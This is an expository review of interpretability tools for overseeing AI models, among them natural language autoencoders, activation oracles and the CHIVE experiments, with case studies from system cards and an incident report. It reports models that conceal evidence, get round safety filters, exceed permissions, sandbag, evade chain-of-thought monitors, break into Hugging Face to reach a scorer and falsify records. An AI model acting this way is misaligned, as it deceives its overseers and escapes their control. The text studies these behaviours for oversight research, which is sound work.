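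A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the concepts. Researchers train a network to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. The training does not name the directions, so a person or a model then reads the texts in which each direction is most active and labels what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the label may describe something that only tends to occur alongside whatever the direction represents, in which case the label could fail on other texts. The overseer gets a list of labels for each token and has to work out how they relate.

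An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The user chooses a stretch of text, gives the oracle the other model's activations from it, and asks a question in ordinary language. The oracle learns from examples with known answers, and researchers hope it can also answer other kinds of question, though the user still has to think of the right question to ask.

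An NLA needs no labelled answers or questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2026, build it from two copies of the model they want to study. They insert an activation into the first copy, the verbaliser, where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser describes the activation in four or five short phrases. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the phrases, and a final linear step converts its own activation into an estimate of the original.

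Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and its estimate ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for phrases that lead to a closer estimate. This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first train the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation, then penalise it for drifting from that style.

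The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of one means perfect reconstruction, and zero means that the NLA does no better than guessing the average every time. NLAs for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8. Each reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

### What a successful reconstruction shows

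A text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still misdescribe it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical description which says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, the second part could be false without affecting the score. The verbaliser could instead write that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only if the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

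An experiment that changes the activation can refute such a claim. The same paper describes how Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", as it should if the feature plays the role they thought it did. But this kind of work takes a lot of effort for each prompt, so an automatic score is attractive.

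The paper's argument is theoretical, but an experiment supports it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) recounts that Zhang and Turner began training an NLA on implausible descriptions instead of sensible summaries. After the full training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA, but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Reconstruction training therefore did little to correct descriptions that were mostly absurd.

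### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims in a description contribute to its reconstruction score, which runs from zero for mismatched activations to one for a perfect reconstruction. The test replaces one specific claim with a false alternative and measures how far the score drops. Dingeto calls the claim grounded if the drop exceeds a set threshold.

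The descriptions from a publicly released NLA that reads Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on average. But of the 1,517 claims Dingeto tested, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The score stayed high when the descriptions were reworded, but fell sharply when the main content words were missing. So the score depended on the general topic, and changing a particular name or fact usually made almost no difference to it.

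Dingeto treats about 2% as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7% or 8%. Dingeto also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the activations directly. They recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the general topic. Many of the details in the descriptions were probably not in the activation and came from the verbaliser instead.

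Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions could help someone choose between a true account of an activation and a false one. The reconstructor, used in place of a human overseer, converted each candidate account into an estimated activation, and the account whose estimate was closest to the real activation was chosen. Descriptions from 40 conversations were each compared with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the correct description was chosen in all 320 comparisons.

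When the rival was the same description with one claim changed, the original won only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations, where chance would be 50%. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the descriptions may not have helped.

In one of these conversations, the user asked about trademark compliance, and the false account had "copyright" in place of "trademark". On average, changing one claim in this way increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, measured as an angle between activations. Lightly rewording an account while keeping every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A reworded but true account therefore tended to score worse than the original account with one claim made false.

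The reconstructor could compare each account with the real activation, which no human overseer could do. But anyone who read the conversation could see at once that it was about trademarks. All of Denamganaï's false claims could be checked this way, so the experiment does not show how well an NLA describes a model's plans or intentions, which reading the conversation would not settle.

The experiment also treated the NLA's own description as true, although NLAs often invent details. If the verbaliser had invented the detail that was later changed, there would be no reason to expect the original description to beat the altered version. Such cases may explain some of the poor result. Dingeto's result does not have this problem, because it concerns whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true.

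The two researchers also looked for private codes, in which the verbaliser uses false wording that only its own reconstructor can interpret. Dingeto trained small NLAs on template-based stories whose facts were all known. Codes developed in all five runs. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

Denamganaï found little sign of a code in the released NLA. When another model rewrote the descriptions, the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to a different activation's description. But about 5% of rewrites moved it more than 25% of that distance, and a reader could not have predicted which ones.

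### Attempts to make the descriptions more reliable

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbaliser for making grounded claims. The verbaliser earned more reward by merging and rearranging sentences, but a separate check found no more grounded claims than before. Dingeto then used a method called RECAP, which changes the model under study instead of the tool that reads it. RECAP adds simple readouts during the model's training and adjusts the model so that these readouts can recover chosen facts from its activations. In the template stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

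The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a very small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose a set of words and trained the model so that probes could tell which of them had just appeared. When an NLA for this model named words from the text, it was correct about 45% of the time, compared with 6% for an NLA on an untreated model. A probe also separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones more reliably, giving a true claim a higher score than a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% on the untreated model.

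An overseer could therefore use the probe to check the description. Dingeto tested this with an adversary that inserted false words into descriptions and chose the ones that gave the best reconstruction score. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while it did no better than chance on the untreated model.

RECAP protects only the facts that someone has chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than a probe on the untreated model. An overseer who knows less than the model may not know which facts to choose. The effect also wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless developers maintain it. A fact that the probe can read may also have no influence on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

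Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to produce descriptions that favour true accounts over closely matched false ones, but has not tested this. This training would require examples in which someone knows which account is true.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes that researchers test a claim by editing it and measuring how the reconstruction changes. They would then push the model's activation in the same direction and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. According to the autoencoder's description, the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and pushed the activation in the matching direction, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

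This is a much better test than reconstruction, because a false claim about the plan should have failed it. The test is harder to apply to a claim that the model believes it is being evaluated. An activation that only detected artificial-looking prompts could respond to the same changes, so the experiment might show that the activation matters without showing what it represents.

### Where NLA descriptions add information

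A description with many invented details can still tell an overseer something useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to estimate a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, and gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in the text. The model answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question.

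The model's activations therefore contained information that it could not report when asked directly, and the NLA revealed some of it. An overseer who knows less than the AI needs this kind of help. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was from the descriptions. In this experiment, a more capable reader could find the missing information in the text. An overseer weaker than the AI would have no such reader to check the descriptions against.

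In another test, Qwen3-8B had to complete clerical tasks with a broken tool. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which it invented a fact or status without admitting it. NLA descriptions of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the records as fake. An overseer who saw only the finished report might see no sign of this.

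Bazzani and Mossing also fed the NLA's verbaliser with activations from many layers and a summary of activations from earlier in the text. They added a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Together these changes improved most of the test results, and the final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

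The judge could reward only claims it could check against the text, so the verbaliser might become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about the model's own processing. The same difficulty arose with the SmartVault's reporter.

More training did not always help either. Every test score improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. So an overseer can learn less from the descriptions even as the reconstruction score rises.

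NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over many tokens so that one description would cover them all. For models with a secret word, averaging made the word harder to recover, because it showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. For fabricated facts, averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the fabricated passage. An overseer would therefore need some idea of what to look for before choosing how much text to average over.

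### Finding behaviour that researchers planted

Researchers often test these tools on models with a planted behaviour, because they can check an investigator's answer against what they planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers, and to hide this. Investigators who had not been told then had to find the behaviour. According to Denamganaï, reading the model's internals helped, but searching the training data was a strong alternative.

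Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave an NLA to an automated investigator working on the same kind of model. The investigator identified the hidden objective without access to the training data. Earlier investigators with sparse autoencoders had not managed this, so the NLA seems to have been an improvement in this case.

In another set of 2025 experiments, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets. In one version, Taboo, each model conceals a particular word. Tools that read activations can often recover the word, but they do not always beat simpler methods. Denamganaï reports that Cywiński and colleagues got better results by writing the beginning of a model's reply and letting the model continue.

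An investigator who also has the model from before the secret was added can compare the two models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the Taboo model and gave the difference to an NLA. They used four original models, with 20 secret words for each, and recovered most of the words. The most informative activations came before the user's prompt, so the investigator did not need the model to say anything.

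This works only if an NLA can describe a combination of activations that was not in its training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". The NLAs named the expected word in 80% to 87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Their descriptions evidently depend on an activation's content in a fairly systematic way, despite the invented details.

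The method worked less well on models trained on bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine, that then misbehaved more widely. It did better than a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

The largest of these tests is AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. According to Denamganaï's summary, the best tools used only the models' text and outperformed those that read activations, including activation oracles. Some tools that worked well by themselves stopped helping when an automated investigator used them.

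Szablewski and colleagues (2026) found that the training method used to plant a behaviour in a model strongly affects how easily a tool can interpret that model. A high success rate in these experiments may therefore reflect a training method that makes the model easy to interpret, and it may not carry over to a model that acquired a similar behaviour differently.

### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

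Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, takes prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in various ways, and the system collects 30 responses to each edited version and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judge model checks whether the measurements support the proposed explanation.

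One of the behaviours was Gemma-3-27B's mistake about a short function that multiplies its first input by a random fraction, rounds down, and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Gemma traced the arithmetic correctly, yet it seems to have relied on the inputs' names, "max" and "min".

Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma got it wrong in 1 of 30. The error rate was 57% with the names "upper" and "lower", and about 10% with "multiplier" and "offset". With a comment explaining what "max" and "min" did in this function, the error rate was still 73%. Removing the rest of the program made little difference.

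The resulting explanation is that names that suggest the limits of a range mislead Gemma. This explanation should generalise to functions Gemma has not yet seen, and it rests on measurements, so nobody has to trust Gemma's account of itself. An investigation cost about $2, but the investigator first had to notice that something was wrong. An overseer who could not work out the function's range would have no reason to investigate an answer that looked normal.

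Karvonen and colleagues then used these investigations to test the three tools. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the chance that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points counted as true cases, and those that had changed it by at most 15 counted as false. The predictor saw the conversation either alone or with the results of up to five uses of one tool.

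The table shows results for 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a true case a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
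| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of 4,433 edits before the researchers removed unclear cases. Allowing more uses of the tools did not help, and neither did having another model, Claude Fable 5, work overnight on better instructions and settings for them.

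### What the descriptions left out

The tools' outputs often mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases in which an edit changed the behaviour. A judge model found an NLA description that explicitly named the cause in only three (0.6%). When the judge read the descriptions for every token in the conversation, including those the predictor had not requested, the figure rose to 1.2%.

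Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one in 47% of the cases where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. But these clues mostly repeated what the predictor could already infer from the conversation, and adding them to its estimate raised the score by only 0.001.

The NLA changed some of the predictor's answers, mostly from "this edit matters" to "this edit has no effect". When Claude Opus 4.8 used it, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Average accuracy hardly changed, but an overseer using the NLA to find what caused a harmful action would have missed more of the real causes.

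In one case, the NLA helped by showing that Gemma had not identified where a user's code came from. A program had reconstructed the code from machine instructions, but Gemma wrongly described an odd expression in it as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the code. The NLA's descriptions repeated this idea and never mentioned reconstructed code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the link between the expression and the trick, and would give the same answer if shown the expression alone.

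In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. Since xqc is a famous streamer, the NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers. Given this description, the predictor said that changing the default would make no difference, but the change made Gemma stop choosing xqc. The predictor had correctly guessed that Gemma was copying the default when it was given only the conversation.

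Supporters of NLAs usually recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which investigators then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues question how much NLAs add even for this purpose. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to find the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

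### Why planted secrets are easier to find

A planted secret often stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation. If a Taboo model's activations point to the moon at the start of its reply and nobody has mentioned the moon, an investigator can guess that "moon" is the secret word. But when Gemma made its mistake about the function, the names "max" and "min" and the wrong range were already in the conversation. The investigator needed to learn that the names had caused the error, and a description that mentions the names and the range does not show this.

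Denamganaï argues that a tool that reads activations can do better than a reader of the conversation only on questions the conversation leaves open. The conversation leaves open both what a secret word is and what caused Gemma's mistake, but the tools helped only with the secret word. The activation also has to contain the answer, and the tool has to extract it.

Karvonen and colleagues do not know what caused the failure. The activations from a single response may not contain the causal relationship, in which case investigators would have to study the network's weights or circuits. The activations may instead contain the relationship but current tools may miss it, or the predictors may not have used the tools well enough.

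Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence that the information is not in the activations. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square marking the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read an NLA description and decided whether the square had influenced the model's answer. The judge's scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the NLA made a clear difference.

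A dangerous goal that an AI acquired in training might resemble a planted secret, because it could be active when nothing in the prompt refers to it. The tools might then be more likely to reveal it than to explain Gemma's mistake. But Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that the kind of narrow training used to plant secrets leaves unusually clear traces in the activations. A goal that developed gradually over long and varied training might be much harder to detect.

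The CHIVE results come from a proxy test, and they have other limits. The behaviours had to occur in at least 30% of responses, so the results don't cover rare failures. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This excluded methods like the one that turned "rabbit" into "mouse", though these tools may be most useful for that kind of intervention.

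### Training models on the results of the experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to predict their own behaviour. After responding to a prompt, the model had to say whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its response. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these yes-or-no questions and a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on about 40,000. The larger model had investigated itself, so its improvement could not have come from copying a stronger investigator's knowledge.

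Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in conversations they had not trained on, including simulated conversations from an automated safety-testing tool. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the same conversations. Most earlier training of this kind had used planted hints and generalised only to similar hints.

The training also improved predictions about planted hints, although it had not included any. In one test, users described a personal dispute and said who they thought was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Afterwards, it correctly predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change, and wrongly predicted one in 9% of the others. The larger model's estimates also improved, but it still rarely answered "yes" and identified only 11% of the cases where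 its verdict changed.

An overseer may not be able to name the possible cause of a model's behaviour, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model identified whether a hint was responsible with 68% accuracy, up from 59%. Qwen3-8B did not improve.

The results were worse for the more varied behaviours that CHIVE found. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations may be harder to explain than the simple decisions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

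Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with questions about Llama's. A model with privileged access should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could, but neither did. Belinda Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models, though only for planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues think the effect may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviours are so varied.

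If a separate model can learn as much as the AI from the same measurements, an overseer could train that model to predict the AI's behaviour instead of training the AI to report on itself. However, the separate model would learn only from behaviour that someone had already noticed and measured.

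## How developers and investigators use explanations of real systems

Developers also read models' reasoning and activations to investigate behaviour that nobody planted. With no known answer to check against, they have to judge an explanation by whether different kinds of evidence agree and what happens when they change something.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains some of the most detailed public cases. A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic gave this model only to a limited set of partners, and the cases come from earlier versions of it.

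### A clean-up that looked like concealment

In one internal coding session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to edit. It found an unauthorised way to edit them and then removed the evidence. In a code comment, it gave an innocent reason for the removal, which was to keep later comparisons of the files clean.

Anthropic examined the session with a sparse autoencoder and the verbaliser from an NLA. During the clean-up, features linked to strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". An overseer could have seen from the actions alone that the model had broken the rules, but the tools added a reason to doubt the model's explanation for removing the evidence.

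Anthropic warns that the verbaliser may invent details. But if it mentions a concept consistently, especially at several points in a text, Anthropic treats this as "solid evidence" that the activations represent the concept. Concealment seems to meet this standard in the clean-up case, because several descriptions from the session mention avoiding detection or looking harmless. This is good evidence that the model represented concealment, but weaker evidence that it removed the traces in order to conceal something, since anyone who reads code that erases its own traces may think of concealment, whatever the author's purpose. Anthropic does not describe changing these activations to see whether the model would then have skipped the clean-up.

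Anthropic is less cautious in the summary of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, where it concludes that features active in several such episodes indicate early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". In one of these episodes, a safety filter blocked a risky setting. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it.

Anthropic judged the model more leniently in its detailed analysis of what appears to be the same episode. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but according to the verbaliser's output, the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded from the features that the model was getting around a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". So similar features counted as evidence of guilt in the clean-up but not here, and the difference came from the verbaliser, which may invent details.

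In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. The model wrote most of this in its reasoning, so an overseer hardly needed other tools to discover the motive. The tools were more useful for judging whether the search had been deliberate. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it was an accident. That inference is suggestive at best, because it depends on the autoencoder having a feature for the relevant intention.

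### Testing an explanation by changing the model

Anthropic tested some of its other explanations by intervening on the model's activations. Researchers collected internal sessions in which an earlier version had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue it many times while they strengthened or weakened various activation patterns.

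Strengthening patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive steps. Strengthening patterns for frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or analytical personality had the opposite effect. In unaltered sessions, the peaceful patterns also tended to be stronger before destructive steps than before comparable harmless ones.

Anthropic infers from this that stopping to think protects against destructive actions by making their risks more salient. This explanation covers a whole class of actions, so an overseer can apply it to cases that nobody has studied, for example by requiring the model to deliberate before any irreversible step. Anthropic is less sure why emotions should matter, and suggests a comparison with how people ruminate when they feel bad.

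A similar experiment showed how easily a feature's label can mislead an overseer. The model had searched for credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers weakened the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means, as an overseer might expect if the feature was driving the search. But strengthening the feature also made the search less common, because the model then often stopped and declared the task unsafe. The feature seems to carry both the idea of the risky action and a warning against it, and an overseer could not have learned from the label alone which had more effect.

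Anthropic found it hard to trace changes in the model's behaviour during training to particular internal patterns, but a simpler method sometimes explained more. Researchers searched the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour and, in some cases, found examples that had directly rewarded it. A developer can act on that explanation by changing the data.

### From one investigation to the next

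Anthropic also used features to monitor training. Researchers listed concepts such as deception and distress, found a feature for each, and flagged training sessions in which one of these features was unusually active. Claude sorted the flagged sessions, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. When researchers found a notable feature while investigating a single session, they added it to the list. This resembles Saunders's accumulating overseer, because what people learn from one bad action helps them notice others.

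In one flagged session, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it considered this. The result was acceptable, so an overseer who looked only at the result would have had no reason to worry. The concern was that rewarding the model for this might teach it to ignore restrictions that it represented as morally binding.

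Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, so explanations affected its decisions. It never used the features directly as a training signal. A model penalised whenever a deception feature was active might learn to deceive without activating it, and the overseer could then no longer rely on that feature to detect deception.

IST, a think tank, reports in its analysis of the card, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that the tools also revealed a training episode in which the model worked out how to hide its actions from a grader without writing this down. Anthropic's researchers looked for similar behaviour in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs revealed cases where this model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

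None of this shows how often the readings are right. Anthropic published only a few of the flagged sessions, chosen because they were informative. Its closest thing to an error rate comes from its work on whether the model suspected it was being tested. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested some awareness of being tested in many test conversations where the model never mentioned it. Overall, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, written or unwritten, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In a control set of ordinary coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness.

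The control makes it unlikely that the verbaliser reports suspicion at random. But the test conversations involved subjects like shutdown and nuclear material, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings might be more common in real high-stakes conversations. A probe for the same kind of suspicion agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, but Anthropic describes the probe as noisy, so the disagreement does not show which tool was wrong.

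### Inferring the motives of agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents. OpenAI then let outside investigators read the agents' chains of thought, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

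The investigators had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list each agent's motives. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
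| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The table only weakly supports this, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two motives. The model that read the transcripts judged that about 60% of agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail and believes the two motives were often hard to separate.

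The agents' existing knowledge is better evidence. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended and had worked out another way to produce the required answers, so stealing the answers would have gained them little. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An investigator who knew how the scoring worked would probably not have guessed this motive without reading the agents' reasoning.

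Many of the agents wanted to alter the records of their actions, but they do not seem to have been interested in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Agents also often wrote that their actions were outside their task, which a model would not write to make itself look good. The records of their actions were less reliable, as about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that METR could detect.

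METR's explanation can be used to predict how agents would behave in other tests. If the agents were targeting the scorer because their tasks were impossible, protecting the solutions would not remove their reason to attack, but removing the impossible tasks might. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible. The investigators could not test this prediction on the model used for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how to address it.

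### Reasoning that reveals less

Investigators may learn less from the reasoning of newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when OpenAI asked it to carry out sabotage.

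These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not how often it would without being told to. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model that has to work through a hard problem in writing has less chance to hide what it is doing.

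OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to Astra revealing less there. OpenAI released the model with monitoring on all external use that involves tools, and said the findings underscore the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

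Anthropic similarly reports that Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Assistants that do the reading

Even candid reasoning is of little use if investigators don't have time to read it. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

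One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, said that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the act. About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves running Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

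Some researchers want to train specialised assistants for this work instead of using general-purpose models. They argue that many oversight questions are hard to answer but have answers that are easy to check, so a developer can generate practice questions in bulk and reward correct answers. More computing power would then lead to a better understanding of AI systems, much as it has led to progress in mathematics and programming.

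An assistant can learn to describe what makes a neuron in another model respond. A second model uses the description to predict when the neuron will be active, and the assistant gets more reward when the predictions are right. In 2024, Choi and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and it wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, which was probably far larger. An assistant could similarly learn to explain behaviour by getting reward when experiments like CHIVE's support its claims about causes.

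Critics ask what happens when nobody can easily check the answer, for instance when an AI cheats in a way that would fool an expert programmer. The reply is that complex claims should break down into simpler ones that people or assistants can check. This may work for a program but is less convincing when the AI relies on concepts or facts that the overseer lacks.

An overseer who relies on an assistant also has to trust it. Supporters reply that specialised assistants can be much smaller than the models they oversee, so they should be less likely to develop strange goals. METR used Sol to investigate copies of itself, and a small separate model would have avoided that problem. But an assistant can be wrong without having any goals. Its reward depends on whether another model can use its descriptions, so it may learn to write for that model and not for people. Supporters concede that this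 probably happens to some extent, though when they compared descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones did seem better.

The AI under oversight might also learn to fool the assistant. It would have less opportunity to learn this if developers used the assistant only for audits, not for training, as Anthropic did with its features. The assistant would then be more trustworthy but could do less to prevent bad behaviour from developing.
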